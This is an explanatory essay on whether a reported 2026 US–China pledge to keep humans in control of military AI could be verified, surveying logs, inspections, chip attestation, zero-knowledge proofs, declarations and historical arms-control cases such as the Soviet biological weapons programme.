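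China's published account of the meeting is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the report doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua published it the day before Bessent spoke, so the omission isn't a denial. China does not appear to have confirmed his account since.

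Trump discussed his trip to China at a press conference on 20 November. Shen and Wang (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times that he wanted to work with China on safeguards for super intelligence, but they mentioned no military pledge (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*). He had warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

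Bessent cited no written text and no procedure for checking the agreement. His phrase "when it says that both sides agree" could refer to a document, or he may have been speaking loosely. Eight days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted in its headline that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

China, Russia and the United States did release a declaration in Shenzhen on another subject, Shen and Wang report, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its own account of their meeting. That earlier statement covered much less than Bessent's, but there is much better evidence that China agreed to it.

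The Daily Signal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Bessent was due to lead the American side in possible regular talks with China on AI risks, including autonomous military systems. This may explain why a Treasury Secretary announced a military agreement. The two governments had already announced in September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. One side could use such a channel to ask about a suspicious attack, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

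### Evidence that a person was involved

Suppose a Chinese drone sinks an American patrol boat at 14:07 one afternoon, and Washington asks whether a person was involved. A full answer would cover four questions:

1. Did a person approve the attack before it happened?
2. Did that person have enough time and information to refuse?
3. Would the drone have held its fire without the approval?
4. Do the same limits apply to drones that no outsider has examined?

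China could produce an officer who answers yes to all four questions, but the officer works for China and so isn't an independent witness. The wreck of the boat would show what hit it and perhaps from which direction, but not who decided to strike it.

Examining the drone might not help much either. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can have the same airframe, engine, camera, radio and warhead, and differ only in their software. One version has the drone send a picture to an operator and wait for a command, while another skips the wait. Engineers could remove the waiting step before a war and restore it before an inspection.

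Older arms control often relied on physical changes that an inspector could see. The United States converted its B-1 bombers to carry only conventional weapons partly by welding a metal sleeve into the mounts for nuclear cruise missiles. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, Russian inspectors could inspect the result. Russia still complained that it couldn't confirm that the United States had permanently converted some B-52 bombers and submarine launch tubes. Software changes are even harder to verify, because engineers can delete an autonomous mode and restore it in the next update.

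A designer could move the approval step into hardware that an inspector could examine, such as a switch in the firing circuit that closes only when the drone receives a coded radio signal. But an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming the signal, so commanders would probably resist the design. The switch also wouldn't prove that a person was involved, because a computer could send the code.

### How much a military can afford to show

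In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons even though both would save money by doing so. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens that side's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming.

Suppose inspectors must see 60% of a drone's software to be confident that it can't skip the approval step, but seeing more than 30% would teach them how to jam or deceive it. No inspection would then satisfy both governments. If a new method let inspectors reach the same confidence after seeing 10%, an agreement would become possible. The percentages are invented, but they show why better inspection tools can matter more than better relations between the two governments.

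Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Inspectors who could establish that Iraq had no banned weapons, for example, could also learn things that would help the United States attack it.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply similar reasoning to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They identify two properties that affect whether states can agree on limits. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. Agreement is hardest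 when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated.

AI has both problems. The same image-recognition model could count lorries for a logistics company or find them for an air strike, and armed forces use AI in offices, repair depots and command posts as well as in weapons. To check a promise of human involvement, inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden military uses of the same drone.

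A total ban would be easier to check than a promise of human involvement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missile, so finding a single one after the deadline would have proved a breach. The promise allows both sides to own drones, so finding one would not show whether humans are involved in its use.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check whether an object matches a known nuclear warhead without revealing anything about the warhead's design. Researchers on AI verification hope to check software in a similar way, without exposing its design.

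### Records of each attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a verification method for autonomous weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the military would record what the operator saw and the command the operator gave. A computer would calculate a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The military would keep the record secret and give only the hash to an international body.

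If Washington later questioned the attack on the patrol boat, China would show the record to that body, which would recalculate its hash. A match would mean nobody had changed the record since China submitted the hash. If China had submitted no hash covering 14:07, the gap would itself be evidence of a breach. The military would need to add random data to each record before hashing it, or a rival could guess a short record's contents and test the guess against the hash.

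Hashes could still reveal how often a military attacks. The military could avoid this by submitting one hash every hour, whether or not anything had happened. Each hash would combine all the records from that hour in a way that lets the military reveal one record without revealing the others.

Such a log could also help show how much time an officer had for each approval. If one officer approved 400 attacks in an hour, each got an average of nine seconds. But the log can't prove that the original entries were true, because a program could press the approval button and enter an officer's name. It also wouldn't cover an attack by a drone without a recorder if no outsider noticed the attack.

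Tamper-evident public logs are a mature technique. Web browsers already use them to detect false certificates for websites. But rival militaries have not agreed to use anything like them for weapons, and they lack equipment that both sides trust to make the original recording.

### Tests in front of a rival

American inspectors could choose a Chinese drone, present it with targets, withhold approval and watch whether it attacks. If it did not attack in 300 trials, they could be fairly confident that this drone needed approval under those conditions. But engineers could replace the software after the inspection, or write software that detects when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests.

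Random selection at short notice would make cheating harder. If 5% of a fleet's drones had a hidden autonomous mode that inspectors could recognise, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such drone about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). But the inspectors would need a complete list of the fleet to draw from, and a government would probably leave off the drones it most wanted to hide.

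Rivals have shared test data before. Under the first START treaty, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia exchanged the data that their missiles sent back by radio during flight tests. Rivals could also witness each other's drone tests without inventing anything new, but by watching a drone fly they would learn about its speed, range and sensors. Testers could instead keep the drone on the ground and feed it simulated images, though they would learn less about how it behaves in combat.

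### Proof of which software ran

Some computer chips use a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which software is running. An inspector who trusts the chip can check the statement against an approved version without reading the code. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that used protected hardware to run safety tests on Meta's AI model Llama 3.1. The model's owner and the auditor could each keep their data hidden from the other. The demonstration used ordinary test questions and did not involve a weapon.

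The chip is the weak point. Later in 2025, researchers including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They used physical access to a server's memory and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys that let them forge these statements. A cloud company can limit physical access to its servers, but in arms control the state under suspicion owns the machine and can easily afford the attack.

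Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove mathematically that a particular program produced a particular result while keeping the program secret, and the other party doesn't have to trust the chip. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could produce such a proof for a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is too slow for a drone in flight, but the military could produce the proof after the attack.

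In the patrol boat case, such a proof could show that the approved software would produce an order to fire if given a certain image and command. It couldn't show that the image came from the drone's camera or that a person gave the command. China might also have run the approved software on one computer while another computer flew the drone.

### Inspectors and data centres

Inspectors could visit drone control rooms to check whether a state has enough operators to approve each target. They could count desks, ask for staff rotas and interview operators without seeing any code. If ten people on a shift supervise a thousand drones that attack at the same time, they can't judge each target. Too few desks would therefore make a promise of individual approval hard to believe, though having enough desks would not prove that anyone used them during a particular attack.

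Other research concerns the large data centres where companies train and run advanced AI. RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on this work. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that some of the technology did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

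Their study covers systems that use thousands of high-end chips, while a drone may carry a single small one. Data-centre monitoring would therefore reveal little about the patrol boat. It might be more useful if a large model in a data centre had helped to plan Bessent's "major military operation". Monitors might establish that the model ran that morning, but not whether a general read its plan before approving it.

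| Method | What it could show about the patrol boat | How a state could get round it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed the record of approval afterwards | Let a program give the approval | Mature technique, but rivals have no known agreement to use it on weapons |
| Witnessed test | A drone of the same type waited for approval that day | Change the software later or hide some drones | Possible now if both sides accept the exposure |
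| Signed statement from a chip | Which software the chip reported | Extract the chip's key | Prototype, with known physical attacks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | What approved software would do with given inputs | Use false inputs or another computer | Research prototypes |
| Inspection of control rooms | Whether there were enough operators to judge each target | Add staff for the visit | Possible now if both sides accept the exposure |
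| Monitoring of data centres | Almost nothing, unless a large model planned the attack | Use computers that nobody has declared | Partly unbuilt or untested in 2025 |

Logs, random tests and visits to control rooms would each catch much of what the other two miss. A government could still cheat by keeping some drones outside the monitoring system, but it would have to train crews, buy parts and run exercises in secret, so more people would know. Even with all three methods, inspectors could not tell an attentive officer from one who approves whatever the screen shows.

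### Declarations without inspectors

The broadest US-led statement on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023 and revised that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. It calls for testing, senior oversight of high-risk uses and the ability to switch systems off. The first version also called for human control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out. Endorsing states agree to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, so each state decides what to disclose.

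The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). China and the United States both supported the call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, supported a longer "Blueprint for Action". In February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, had signed its declaration, and that neither China nor the United States had. Signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

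The A Coruña text includes a request that states share information about their national oversight where this is consistent with national security. Sharing it could help the public learn which offices exist, but wouldn't let anyone inspect them. Support from the two largest military powers fell even though no inspections were requested at the summits, so fear of intrusive checks can't be the whole reason. Either government may object to a particular phrase or see less benefit in being on the list of supporters.

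| Text | United States | China | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Led it | Did not endorse | States publish what they consider appropriate |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Supported | Supported | No inspections |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Supported | Did not support | No inspections |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | States share information where security allows |
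| Trump–Xi statement, 2026 | Announced by Bessent | No confirmation found | None described |

The UN weapons convention is the main forum for a binding text on autonomous weapons. Halfway through its review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early that week, according to Løvold of Lex International, which supports a treaty.

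The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold describes how delegates weakened the text overnight to win over Russia and the United States. They first replaced "protocol" with "an instrument" that was presumed to become a protocol, then dropped the presumption. The draft still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning, but Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone.

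States therefore have a mandate to work on an instrument but have not settled what it will forbid or whether it will bind them. It has no verification clause yet, and drafting one would be difficult before anyone knows what inspectors should look for. The convention's existing protocol on blinding lasers has no such clause either. Supporters could write a treaty outside the forum, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. That treaty allows fact-finding missions, but China, Russia and the United States never joined it.

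### A ban that the Soviet Union broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that even a clear promise can be hard to check without inspections. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, which is much firmer wording than Bessent's, but it created no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

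The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the convention's official copies. In the years around 1975, when the convention took effect, the Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian work. Vaccine makers and weapons makers use similar fermentation tanks, so a building's equipment was weak evidence of its purpose.

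In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

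Secrecy also led the Soviet side to misjudge the Americans. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a similar programme, despite twenty years of official American statements to the contrary, until he visited American sites in December 1991.

States later drafted inspection rules for the convention, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. This is an example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and an American official could make the same argument today against opening a drone's software to Chinese inspectors.

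The Soviet case shows that a firm ban, public support for it and a good reputation among some foreign scientists are poor substitutes for inspection. It doesn't show that China or the United States would cheat on human involvement. A government can have its own reasons to keep people in charge of major attacks, since few leaders want software to start a war.

### A pledge that analysts judge by missiles

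When China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, it promised never to use one first under any circumstances. No inspector can verify this before a war. Analysts instead ask whether China's nuclear forces look like those of a country that plans only to retaliate.

For decades, China's nuclear forces mostly matched its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China had few warheads and generally kept them apart from its missiles in peacetime, which made a surprise attack slow to prepare and unlikely to destroy a larger power's arsenal. This posture was evidence that China meant the pledge, because a country that intended to strike first would have weakened itself by adopting it.

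Evidence about whether China would keep its no-first-use nuclear pledge has become less clear. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024, and satellite images have revealed more than 300 new missile silos. China is also improving its ability to detect incoming missiles and launch its own before they land. A larger force on higher alert would help China retaliate after an attack, which fits the pledge, but it would also make a first strike more practical. Observers who agree on the number of silos can therefore still disagree about their purpose.

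In 1982, the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Western analysts doubted the pledge at the time, partly because Soviet forces in Europe seemed ready to use nuclear weapons early. After German reunification, East German military records indicated that the Warsaw Pact had still prepared for early use, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

Analysts checking for human involvement in military AI could look first at communications. A military that wants a person to approve each attack needs radio links that survive jamming, enough trained operators, and exercises in which drones turn back when they lose contact. Rivals can observe some of this through satellites, radio receivers and procurement notices. If either military bought thousands of attack drones for places where it expected to have no radio link, its rival could reasonably conclude that the drones would attack without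 a person approving each target. The rival still wouldn't know whether a person had launched the operation, and Bessent's narrowest version requires only that a person did.
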